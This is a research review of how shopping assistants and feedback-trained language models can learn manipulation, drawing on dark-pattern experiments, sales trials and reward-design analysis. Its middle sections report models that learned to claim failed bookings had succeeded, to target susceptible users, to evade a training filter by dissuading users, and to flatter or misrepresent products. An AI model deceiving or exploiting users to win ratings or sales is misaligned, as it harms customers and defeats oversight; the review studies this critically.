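Older evidence comes from studies of dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people, such as a price in small grey print. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz (2022) describes two experiments he ran with Jamie Luguri on large samples that resembled the American online population. In the first, the researchers told participants that they had signed them up for a data protection plan, which was free at first and then charged a monthly fee, but which everyone could decline. The mild version of the dark pattern offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and people who chose the second had to state that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added as many as three screens with ten-second timers, then a final question in which "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

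| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | Expressed anger | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% | 5.7% | not given |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% | 12.8% | 11.1% |

A one-step learner rewarded for acceptances would choose the aggressive version. If the reward also subtracted a penalty for each person who quit, the mild version would win once that penalty exceeded 1.25 acceptances. Even if nobody quit the plain choice, it would beat the mild version only if the penalty exceeded nine acceptances. A reward that accounts for lost customers could therefore move a seller from aggressive to mild manipulation without making it honest.

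In the second experiment, the researchers asked half of the 3,777 participants whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third said yes, which meant accepting it, and half of those did not realise they had accepted. An assistant rewarded for purchases would be rewarded for all of these acceptances. The price made no clear difference, with 19.8% accepting at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99.

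In the same experiment, some people read a message similar to the kettle shop's false deadline, which said that only three trial memberships were left and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds. Luguri and Strahilevitz report in their 2021 journal article of the same name that this kind of message did not make people more likely to accept. The doubling of sales to hurried visitors in the running example therefore remains an assumption, though an average over everyone could hide a group that responds. The message did improve people's mood compared with the plain version, so a shop that watched for unhappy customers would have had no warning.

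Other experiments have also found that dark patterns work. *Dark patterns in online shopping*, by Sin, Harris and colleagues, found that every pattern tested made people more impulsive in an imaginary purchase. *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, by Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026), found that these designs significantly change behaviour, though the effects vary widely in size, and that attempts to counter them have mostly failed.

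Schaffner and colleagues also found few links between people's traits and how strongly they respond. That seems at odds with Strahilevitz's results, where dark patterns raised acceptance by 10.6 points among people with at most a high-school education and by 4.2 among graduates. If Schaffner and colleagues are right, data on age or politics would do little to improve a bandit's targeting. That isn't very reassuring, because a tactic that works on nearly everyone can be used without targeting.

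### Effective designs that help the buyer

A design that changes behaviour may be helping people, so *The transaction test*, by Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, measured whether a design made people choose against their own stated values. The researchers first asked each person how much data protection was worth to them. They then offered two entertainment packages that were equivalent except that the cheaper one involved selling the buyer's data. The discount was €2.50 less than the person's own figure. Someone who valued protection at €4 would save only €1.50 by giving it up, so choosing the cheaper package was a mistake by their own valuation. The researchers paid people to choose consistently.

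Among 7,430 people in six European countries, 38% made this mistake with a plain design and 47% with a dark pattern. Hiding the terms behind extra clicks raised the rate most, by 12 percentage points. Asking people to confirm their choice did not help.

Bogliacino and colleagues also put some participants under time pressure. Mistakes rose to 45% with the plain design and 51% with the dark patterns, but the dark patterns added fewer mistakes than they did without time pressure. This gives some reason to doubt that manipulation works best on people in a hurry, although none of the three patterns was a false deadline.

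In a second study, the researchers set the value of each package and paid people the difference between value and price. Hidden terms raised the mistake rate from 36% to 79%. A design with emotive wording and a coloured button raised it by 18 percentage points when it promoted the worse package and lowered it by 15 when it promoted the better one. A learner rewarded for selling one package would adopt the emotive design in either case, so buyers would gain only if the seller was promoting the better package.

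### A chatbot that sold more without more returns

The best field evidence suggests that an assistant can sell substantially more without obvious harm to buyers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. One covered 44,614 customers who asked for help before buying. Two-thirds reached a chatbot built on a language model, and the rest got an automatic message that no help was available.

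The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. It also raised the share of customers who bought from about 6.0% to 7.3%, a 21.7% increase. The return rate, which the researchers tracked for a year, did not clearly change. The share of ratings with four or five stars rose by 4.5%, though that could be due to chance.

Being turned away may have put some customers off, which would exaggerate the chatbot's effect. In another comparison, customers served by the chatbot, with a human taking over when needed, spent 11.5% more than those served only by humans, but this result too is statistically uncertain. The platform did not release the conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from answering questions and how much from pressing people to buy. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two others consulted for it.

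The steady return rate is also weaker evidence than it sounds. About 18% of the chatbot's buyers would not otherwise have bought. If they returned 10% of their orders and the other buyers returned 5%, the overall rate would rise only from 5% to 5.9%. With about 3,000 buyers, the trial would have had roughly a one in six chance of showing a clear difference.

Two of the larger trials give firmer support. In one, with 4.8 million customers, adding AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2.1% and cut the return rate by 3.9%. In the other, AI-written notifications raised the share of customers who bought by 3.0% and cut the return rate by 11.4%, although their effect on total sales was unclear. If the AI-written text had mainly led people to buy things they didn't want, returns should have gone up. Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no written description before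 the AI-written ones were added, so there was a lot to gain from telling people what they were buying.

### When manipulation has the advantage

The data protection plan offered dubious benefits and the sponsored books were picked at random, whereas the shopping platform had products that people were already asking about. This difference probably explains much of the contrast in results, as the kettle shop example can illustrate.

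The fewer visitors a product suits, the smaller the share of the others a manipulative tactic has to sell to before it outsells good advice. Suppose 200 visitors in 1,000 would want the kettle if they knew the relevant facts. Plain advice sells to 100 of them, and better advice sells to 120. A false deadline annoys some of them, so it sells to only 80. To outsell the better advice, it must also sell to more than 40 of the 800 visitors who have no good reason to buy, or 5%. Now suppose the kettle is so poor that only 20 visitors would want it. At the same success rates, better advice sells to 12 of them and the deadline sells to 8. The deadline then outsells the better advice if it fools more than 4 of the other 980 visitors, or 0.4%.

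A learner that can tell these visitors apart can advise the 200 honestly and use the deadline only on the 800. Honest advice about the kettle sells nothing to people who wouldn't want it once informed, so any tactic that gets a few of them to buy will sell more. The premise about a recognisable group is most likely to hold in this situation.

An honest assistant can respond to this only by offering those visitors something else. A shop with forty kettles may have one that suits them, and a reward that counts all purchases equally will give full credit for that sale. An assistant rewarded only for selling one sponsor's product gets no reward for suggesting an alternative. The results for sponsored books are therefore more worrying for advertising than for a retailer with a wide range.

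Manipulation also has more of an advantage over plain advice when the later harm falls partly on people other than the seller. Holtz summarises earlier work by Nosko and Tadelis, who found that buyers let down by one seller think worse of the whole marketplace. A seller who misleads buyers there therefore harms others in the marketplace too, and the platform's owner has a reason to care about all of that harm. Good advice has more time to bring in sales in a shop that depends on regular customers.

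None of these experiments compares manipulation with an equally strong effort to persuade honestly. Salvi and colleagues' neutral chat only repeated catalogue descriptions. A sixth version of their shop could tell a model to find the book that best fits each reader and make the strongest truthful case for it. This would show how much of persuasion's advantage depends on steering people towards the wrong book.

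## What happened when language models were trained on user and buyer feedback

The assistants in the flight and book experiments steered customers because researchers told them to. A seller who rewards purchases gives no such order, so the argument against purchase rewards needs evidence that training on feedback leads a language model to use tactics nobody asked for. Researchers have seen this with simulated users. The evidence from real customers is more reassuring, but it comes from systems with added restraints or from studies that didn't check for lies.

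### Lying about a failed booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. They trained it further in a loop:

1. The model talked to a batch of simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10.
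3. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the worst-rated sixteenth.
4. They adjusted the model so that it became more likely to write the thumbs-up replies and less likely to write the thumbs-down ones.
5. They repeated all this until the ratings stopped rising.

They did this in four settings, and at first assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour.

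| Setting | Turns | What earned a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Supporting a harmful urge | Encourage drinking, theft or violence |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking help | 2 | Not admitting that the booking had failed | Claim success, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky step | 2 | The user taking the step and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |

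In the booking setting, the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users gave low ratings to an assistant that mentioned it. The trained model often told users the booking had gone through, which is clearly manipulation, though agreeing with a user isn't always. Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"), or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

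The therapy and political settings end after one reply, so they are structured as contextual bandits. The context is the user's background and message, the arm is the reply, and the payoff is the rating. A one-step learner can therefore pick up harmful behaviour even when its actions are open-ended text. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the model didn't become much more harmful.

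These results suggest that a model may learn that lying is rewarded even if it almost never lies at first. Outside the risky-advice setting, Llama behaved well almost all the time before this training, and it explored only through the randomness in its replies. It still learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues suggest that the training responded to slight differences between replies that were all harmless at first. In the kettle shop, a model might learn that "prices do change" sells slightly better than saying nothing about the price, then that "this price may not last" sells better still, and reach the false deadline in small steps.

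The same thing happened with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. All these models date from 2024, and it might take longer to happen in a newer model with better safety training.

### Finding the susceptible few

Most people in distress don't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. LinUCB targets hurried visitors in the kettle shop in the same way, but they are a group five times as large. The researchers tested for this targeting only in the therapy setting.

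The user profiles made targeting easy because they described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful. Removing obviously sensitive facts from a seller's customer profiles may therefore not prevent targeting if another recorded fact correlates with susceptibility.

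When the profiles and opening messages were identical, the model had to work out during the conversation who was susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. As with the phone users in the kettle shop, worse information led to more people getting responses intended for someone else.

Standard tests of flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users, 2% of whom were susceptible, presumably because the tests lacked the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed the problem either, because when the researchers gave a similar model a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

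### Filters that removed the lie and left the motive

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although they improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. That was harder for the filter to detect. It would also be harder for customers to detect than a false booking claim, which they would discover when they had no ticket.

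The therapy and political results are more surprising because the trained model still became harmful after the filter removed much of the harmful material. The model seems to have learned from borderline conversations that more encouragement earned higher ratings, and then gone further than any example it had trained on. A shop that deletes every false deadline from its training data could have the same problem if the pushier messages among those left always sell more. These filters screened only training data, though. A filter that checks each reply before a customer sees it could still block a false deadline.

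### How far to trust simulated users

Williams and colleagues chose how many users were susceptible and what those users would reward. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can find and exploit such people, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much a seller would gain from exploiting them. The researchers say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and didn't try to estimate how often it would. They also call parts of the setup unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works and a risky step that users always enjoy.

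The booking result is probably the most relevant to shopping, because it doesn't depend on anyone being gullible. Any customer might thank an assistant for a booking if they can't see that it failed. A real traveller would find out later, so a company could remove much of the reward for lying by waiting until after the trip to ask for a rating. Waiting wouldn't work for the false deadline, because someone who buys a kettle in a hurry may never check whether the price went up.

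### Sales pitches trained to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested something closer to a purchase reward. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty customers, all of them characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read two pitches for the same product and chose which seller to buy from. The researchers then trained each model on the winning pitches. They also trained a second version of each model to predict what the customers had thought of the pitches, in addition to training it on the winners. The prompt always told the models to stay true to the product description.

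| Model | Training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.26% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.93% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.08% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.52% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract says that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version trained only on winning pitches gained 6.3 percentage points in sales, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in relative terms. The other version gained 5.9 points, and its misrepresentation rose by 14.0%. A "sale" here is a win in a forced choice between two pitches, where nobody could leave without buying, so these gains don't measure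 how many more products a shop would sell.

The rise in misrepresentation is small in absolute terms. Across 1,024 test products, Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches to 25 or 27, and Qwen went from about 9 to 15 or 13. If we treat the pitches as independent, each of these differences could easily be due to chance. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the pitches. In three passes over the untrained Llama's pitches, it flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% as misleading. Most of Llama's apparent increase comes from the one low pass.

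A second round of experiments, in which El and Zou described the simulated customers by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, gives the result some support. Misrepresentation again rose in every trained version, most sharply from 2.44% to 3.58% in one version of Llama. Averaged over both rounds, the rate went from 1.7% before training to 2.1% after. That difference could still be chance, but the consistent rise is better evidence of a real effect than any single row of the table.

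The extra false claims can't be what made the pitches win. The Llama version that learned from customers' thoughts misrepresented products in about 0.3% more of its pitches. Even if each of those pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 of its 5.9-point gain. Qwen misrepresented more products but gained almost nothing. Some of these claims may be a side effect of the models learning a more promotional style. For example, one trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone.

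In a small test, 38 real people compared pitches from the untrained Llama with those from the version that had learned from customers' thoughts. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. So the simulated customers predicted human preferences fairly well here, though the participants spent no money. El and Zou didn't check whether people were more likely to prefer the misleading pitches.

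### More claims, less accuracy

A much larger experiment with real people, on political persuasion, found a clearer drop in honesty. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to language models that tried to change their minds on political issues. To make some models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. A shop could use the same method to pick the replies it expected to lead to a sale.

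This method added 2.3 points, on a 100-point scale, to the average change of opinion produced by two open Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points for the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts may have been too alike for choosing among them to matter much.

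The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One likely reason is that people found conversations with more factual claims more convincing. Choosing replies by their predicted effect added about one checkable claim per conversation with the Llama models. A model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong, even if the training doesn't favour false claims over true ones. A shop's assistant might, for example, give five reasons to buy a kettle when it can support only three.

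Their results on personalisation are more reassuring. Giving models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The models in Williams's therapy test gained from targeting because the researchers built two sharply different kinds of user. Real people seem to differ much less in how they respond to political arguments. They may differ more in how they respond to sales tactics, as Kaptein and Eckles found with book recommendations, so targeting could still work in shops.

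### When feedback came from live users

Companies have also trained on reactions from the people who use their products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a Meta chatbot trained to write replies that people would mark with a "love" reaction. In a live test of three versions, each given at least a million prompts, the chatbot received more "love" reactions the more weight its training gave them. The version with the greatest weight also started to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because a warm goodbye is an easy way to get a "love" reaction. This habit is fairly harmless, but the chatbot learned it from real users' reactions without anyone asking for it.

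The GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025 was a more serious case. The new reward based on users' ratings may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. The company also thinks the model's memory of past chats sometimes made the problem worse.

Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT‑4o, its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Some testers had doubts, and OpenAI later said it had been wrong to go ahead despite them. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to put much more weight on long-term satisfaction.

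Users' approval was both part of the reward and one of the tests of whether the training had worked. A shop would make the same mistake if it rewarded an assistant for purchases and then judged the training by total sales.

Meta has also trained a model to write ads that get more clicks, a result that sellers want. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, AdLlama, which rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers collected past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which version would get more clicks. They then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model.

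Most such ads are meant to sell something, but Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases were too rare and gave a much noisier signal. In one respect, a click reward is worse for buyers than a purchase reward, because a misleading ad gets full credit for a click even if the person looks at the product and leaves without buying. A purchase reward would give the ad no credit in that case.

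A ten-week test in early 2024 compared AdLlama with a model that imitated good ads, among about 35,000 American advertisers. AdLlama increased the share of views that led to a click by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations.

The main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads, but not whether the text was true. Each advertiser had to approve the text before it ran, which would catch many innocent mistakes. But an advertiser who likes the extra clicks has little reason to reject an exaggeration. AdLlama also learned from one batch of past ads without experimenting on its own, so it had less chance to discover new tactics than a bandit algorithm that keeps learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would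 remove that limit.

### A sales agent on a hundred websites

The closest thing to a public test of a purchase-trained assistant is a trial of Javo, a sales agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B. Tannenbaum (2026), who heads the company that sells Javo, reports the trial in *Selling in the Wild*. He doesn't claim any independent statistical review or registration of the study, and some details don't match. For example, the margin for judging Javo no worse than human staff is 10% in the plan and 7% in the results.

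Javo learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations. The company first trained it to imitate the seller's side. It then gave the model 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Another 34,000 examples taught the model not to offer unauthorised discounts or make claims that the shop's catalogue didn't support.

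From May to September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent built on GPT-5.2, to no agent or, on some sites, to human staff. Both AI agents disclosed that they were AI. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, with a plausible range of 5 to 15%. People who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy than those who chatted with the GPT-5.2 agent. Javo did about as well as human staff, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation.

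These extra sales did not appear to lead to more returns. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% with no agent, and complaints didn't rise either. Javo raised the share of visitors who bought by 8%, so about 7% of its buyers would not otherwise have bought. If those extra buyers had returned things at twice the usual rate, the overall return rate would have risen to about 4.4%, and a trial with this many orders would probably have detected that. This return data is stronger evidence than the steady return rate in the chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues, though return rates still don't count customers who regret a purchase but keep it.

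Auditors found pressure tactics, such as false urgency and invented popularity, in 0.01% of Javo's turns and 0.05% of GPT-5.2's. The audit covered about 2,000 conversations for each agent, plus any that software or customers had flagged. The results suggest that both agents used very little pressure, but at roughly four turns per conversation, 0.01% is about one turn, which is too few to show that Javo used less than GPT-5.2.

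But both agents were instructed not to use false scarcity or urgency, and had filters to catch such tactics. If the kettle shop added the same filters, its records would show few false deadlines whether or not training had made the assistant more likely to invent them. The trial is decent evidence that an assistant can learn to sell more under these restraints without a rise in returns, but it doesn't show what the training would have done without the restraints.

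### Removing the constraint examples

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a partial answer. Tannenbaum tested a version of Javo without the 34,000 constraint examples. The experiment used simulated buyers to measure how well this version sold, and a separate set of retail tasks to measure how well it followed store policy.

| Version | Selling score, out of 10 | Store-policy tasks passed |
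|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Javo without constraint examples | 7.13 | 58% |
| Javo | 7.01 | 73% |
| Best general-purpose model | 6.21 | 73% |

Sales training without the constraint examples lowered the model's score on the policy tasks from 65% to 58%, while training with them raised it to 73%. So training a model to sell can make it less likely to follow rules that the training data doesn't cover, much as OpenAI's reward based on ratings weakened an existing restraint.

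The constraint examples seem to have had little effect on selling scores. The difference of 0.12 points is small enough to be chance, so a shop that left them out to increase sales would gain almost nothing on this measure. However, the policy tasks test only whether a model follows store rules and completes account requests correctly. A model could fail them without lying to anyone, or pass them all and still give buyers a false deadline whenever the rules didn't forbid it.

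### The rival agent's missing 6%

Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent. The GPT-5.2 agent therefore apparently earned about 6% less than no agent (1.100 / 1.169 ≈ 0.94), a result Tannenbaum doesn't report or explain. This is odd, because the earlier chatbot that Fang and colleagues studied raised sales substantially.

Only 8% of visitors chatted with either agent, and everyone else saw the same chat button and greeting whichever agent they had. The difference between Javo and GPT-5.2 must therefore come from the visitors who chatted. When planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 2.2% of all visitors and 8% of those who chatted would buy. On those figures, people who chat make about 29% of all purchases. If 21.6% more of them bought, total purchases would rise by about 6%. For revenue to rise by 16.9%, their orders would also have to be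 about 30% larger. Tannenbaum had expected a difference of 1 to 4%.

One possible explanation is that the greeting, which popped up after 25 seconds on product pages, annoyed people who never chatted. That would have reduced sales for both agents, and Javo would have made up the loss while GPT-5.2 didn't. Chance could also account for part of the gap, since both estimates are uncertain by five points or more in either direction. There may also be an error in how the study measured or combined revenue.

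GPT-5.2 may have talked people out of buying, which is the explanation that matters most here. To cause the whole 6% shortfall, it would have had to lose about a fifth of what its chat users would otherwise have spent. If it lost those sales by truthfully telling customers that a sofa wouldn't fit or that a cheaper room was just as good, then some of Javo's advantage came from no longer giving that advice. The published figures also fit a more innocent explanation, because GPT-5.2 asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 61% of conversations, compared with 82% for Javo, and was less likely to resolve an objection. Someone could tell these explanations apart by reading the conversations in which GPT-5.2's customers left without buying and judging whether they had good reason to leave.

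### The experiment nobody has published

These studies make it likely that a model trained on feedback will learn manipulative tactics when some users reward them and little restrains it. They also suggest that a company can train an assistant to sell more without an obvious rise in lies or returns if it adds restraints, but they don't show how much of that result is due to the restraints. Williams and colleagues deliberately included users who rewarded bad behaviour, while Tannenbaum suppressed manipulative tactics, so we can't tell whether real buyers would have rewarded them.

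To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model on real purchases, one with restraints and one without, and compare what each says to different kinds of customer. They would also need to debrief buyers and let them reconsider, as Salvi and colleagues did. A company would have good ethical reasons not to use the unrestrained copy on its customers.

A safer first step would be to test the version of Javo without constraint examples, which already exists, on messages that customers sent during the trial. Its makers could turn the filters off, keep the replies from customers, and ask auditors to count false deadlines and invented claims. The auditors would need to read about 30,000 turns from each version to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.05%. They would also have to include plenty of customers who seemed hurried or unsure.

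## What a welfare-aware reward would have to measure

Auditors can check a sample of conversations for lies, but an assistant in training needs a score for every conversation it learns from. A welfare-aware reward counts both whether the user bought something and whether the outcome was good for them, by their own informed judgement. To calculate it, a shop has to decide what to compare the outcome with and find out what the user would think if they knew everything relevant.

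### The value of the outcome

One way to define the welfare part of the reward is

G(a, x) = E[u(y) | a, x] − E[u(y) | a₀, x]

Here x is the context, a is the tactic the assistant used and a₀ is plain advice. The outcome y is what the visitor ends up with, which may be this kettle, another one or none. The function u measures how much the visitor values that outcome once they know the relevant facts and how the assistant influenced them. E is the average over visitors with the same context. G is therefore how much better or worse off, on average, the tactic leaves these visitors than plain advice would have.

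Suppose leaving without a kettle has a value of zero. An endorsed purchase then has a positive value, and an unendorsed one usually has a negative value, since the buyer has to keep an unwanted kettle or return it. Someone with a working kettle at home who decides not to buy another gets zero, which is better than buying one they don't want. If plain advice would have led them to buy it, an assistant that talks them out of the purchase earns credit. A purchase reward never gives credit for a sensible decision not to buy. The assistant can't score well by driving everyone away, because people who would have been glad of a kettle would miss out on its value.

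Subtracting the plain-advice term is meant to show whether the assistant helps or harms a group of customers. It doesn't change which tactic scores highest for a given visitor, because it subtracts the same amount from every tactic's score. The result depends on the quality of the plain advice. If that advice were just a list of specifications, a pushy assistant that also answered questions might look helpful by comparison.

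### The kettle shop under three rewards

Suppose hurried visitors endorse 90% of their purchases after plain advice and 40% after the false deadline, and return half of the purchases they don't endorse. These are invented figures. The average reward per hurried visitor is then as follows:

| Reward | Plain advice | False urgency | What the learner settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 0.10 | 0.20 | False urgency |
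| Purchases kept | 0.095 | 0.14 | False urgency |
| Endorsed purchases | 0.09 | 0.08 | Plain advice |

Counting returns narrows the gap in reward, but plain advice still earns less unless buyers return more than about 91% of the purchases they don't endorse. If they return a share r of those purchases, the reward for kept purchases is 0.10 − 0.01r for plain advice and 0.20 − 0.12r for the alternative.

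Counting endorsed purchases gives the right answer here but is cruder than G. It gives zero whether a buyer leaves with nothing or with a kettle they don't want, so the assistant loses nothing by pushing a kettle on someone who will never be happy with it.

### What it costs to find out

Detecting the difference in purchases takes about 200 hurried visitors per tactic, which the shop would get in four days at 1,000 visitors a day. The difference in endorsed purchases is a tenth as large, so detecting it equally reliably takes about 12,200 hurried visitors per tactic, or eight months, and the shop has to get an informed judgement from roughly 3,700 buyers. If it asked only one buyer in ten, the test would take almost three years.

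Much of this cost comes from scoring an unwanted kettle as zero. The next table instead counts it as a loss, relative to the gain from a kettle the buyer wants.

| Loss from an unendorsed purchase | Plain advice | False urgency | Hurried visitors needed per tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 12,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.068 | 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.020 | 360 |
| 1 | 0.080 | −0.040 | 160 |

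If an unwanted purchase is as bad for the buyer as a wanted one is good, the harm is slightly easier to detect than the extra sales. So welfare should be easiest to measure where mistakes hurt buyers most, as with a non-refundable holiday. It is harder to measure for cheap goods with free returns, where each buyer has less at stake.

Sellers will rarely train on buyers' welfare alone. A more likely reward is purchases plus λG, where G is buyers' welfare and λ is its weight. False urgency brings in 0.10 more purchases per hurried visitor than plain advice does. With a loss of 1, it lowers G by 0.12, so plain advice earns the higher reward if λ is above 0.83. With a loss of 0, it lowers G by only 0.01, so λ has to be above 10. A seller could therefore include welfare in the reward but weight it too low to stop the assistant from lying to hurried visitors.

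### Why behaviour alone is ambiguous

It would be much cheaper to infer welfare from what people do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this can fail even for a company that only wants to make its users happy. They model someone scrolling through a feed as having an impulsive side, which reacts to the latest item, and a thoughtful side, whose preferences count as the person's real ones. On average,

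session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − w)/(1 − q) − pw/(1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful side still wants more, and p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side. The value of an item is v, and w is what the user could get by doing something else.

Take q = ½, v = 3 and w = 1. If nothing triggers the user's impulsive side, they look at two items and gain 4. The company can double the session to four items by making content more satisfying, which raises q to ¾ and the user's gain to 8. It can also do so by making content more compulsive, which raises p to ⅔ and cuts the user's gain to 2. The company sees the same session length in both cases. If it keeps raising p, sessions grow to six items and the user gains nothing. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, so maximising session length leads to the point where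 they are about to leave.

Sales figures are ambiguous in the same way. The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the judgement of a person's thoughtful side is what counts. A test based on informed endorsement makes much the same assumption.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observing behaviour. They suggest using surveys to find out where behaviour is a good guide. The kettle shop could ask a few hundred buyers of each type whether they stand by their purchase. If tactics that sell more to ordinary visitors also get more endorsements from them, the shop can keep learning from sales to that group. It would need a different reward for hurried visitors, where sales and endorsements diverge.

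They also suggest learning from interruptions. A break gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave, but has little effect on someone who still wants to continue. A shop could ask a random share of buyers to confirm their order the next day. If many more orders disappeared after false urgency than after plain advice, that would be a warning, though some of those buyers might have needed the item the same day. An immediate "are you sure?" is probably too weak, since asking for confirmation didn't reduce mistakes in the experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues.

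Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against making it the only goal to minimise unwanted use, because a product that nobody uses would meet that goal. An assistant trained on a reward that only penalised unendorsed purchases would likewise learn to sell nothing.

### Comparing what people would pay

Economists can judge the quality of a choice without deciding for people what they should want. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, ask someone how much they would pay for the same thing under two descriptions. One is the description they would normally see, which may be hard to interpret, and the other states the consequences plainly. The gap between the two prices measures how badly the person misunderstood the normal description.

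Suppose a visitor would pay £25 for a kettle after a plain description and £35 after talking to the assistant. At a price of £30 they buy it and lose £5 by their own informed valuation. The £10 gap between the two amounts is the most they could lose at any price. Suppose instead that the assistant disparages the kettle, and a visitor who would have paid £35 after a plain description will pay only £25. At the same £30 price, they don't buy it and miss out on £5 of value. Returns and surveys of buyers can't detect this mistake.

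Ambuehl and colleagues used the method to test two versions of a lesson on compound interest, only one of which included practice questions with feedback. Participants valued investments described by their interest rate, and also the equivalent future sums of money, without being told that the two were the same. Both versions raised test scores and made people value the investments more, which seemed to correct the usual tendency to underestimate compound growth. But only the version with practice and feedback improved people's choices on average. After the other version, some people overcorrected, and those who had already overestimated growth became more wrong.

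The researchers then tested the parts of the lesson without practice separately. One version removed most of the substance but kept the rhetoric, such as a supposed remark by Einstein on the power of compound interest. It changed people's valuations about as much as the full lesson did but taught them almost nothing. Another version, with the substance and no rhetoric, raised test scores but hardly changed valuations. A shop should therefore be wary of treating customers' knowledge as proof that they chose well, since they might know the kettle's capacity and wattage and still have bought it because of the sales pitch.

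The method also works well despite some other biases. Someone who gives too little weight to the future will undervalue a durable kettle by about the same factor under both descriptions, so the comparison between two sales tactics still holds. This is true only if the price is small relative to the buyer's means and the plain description is clear.

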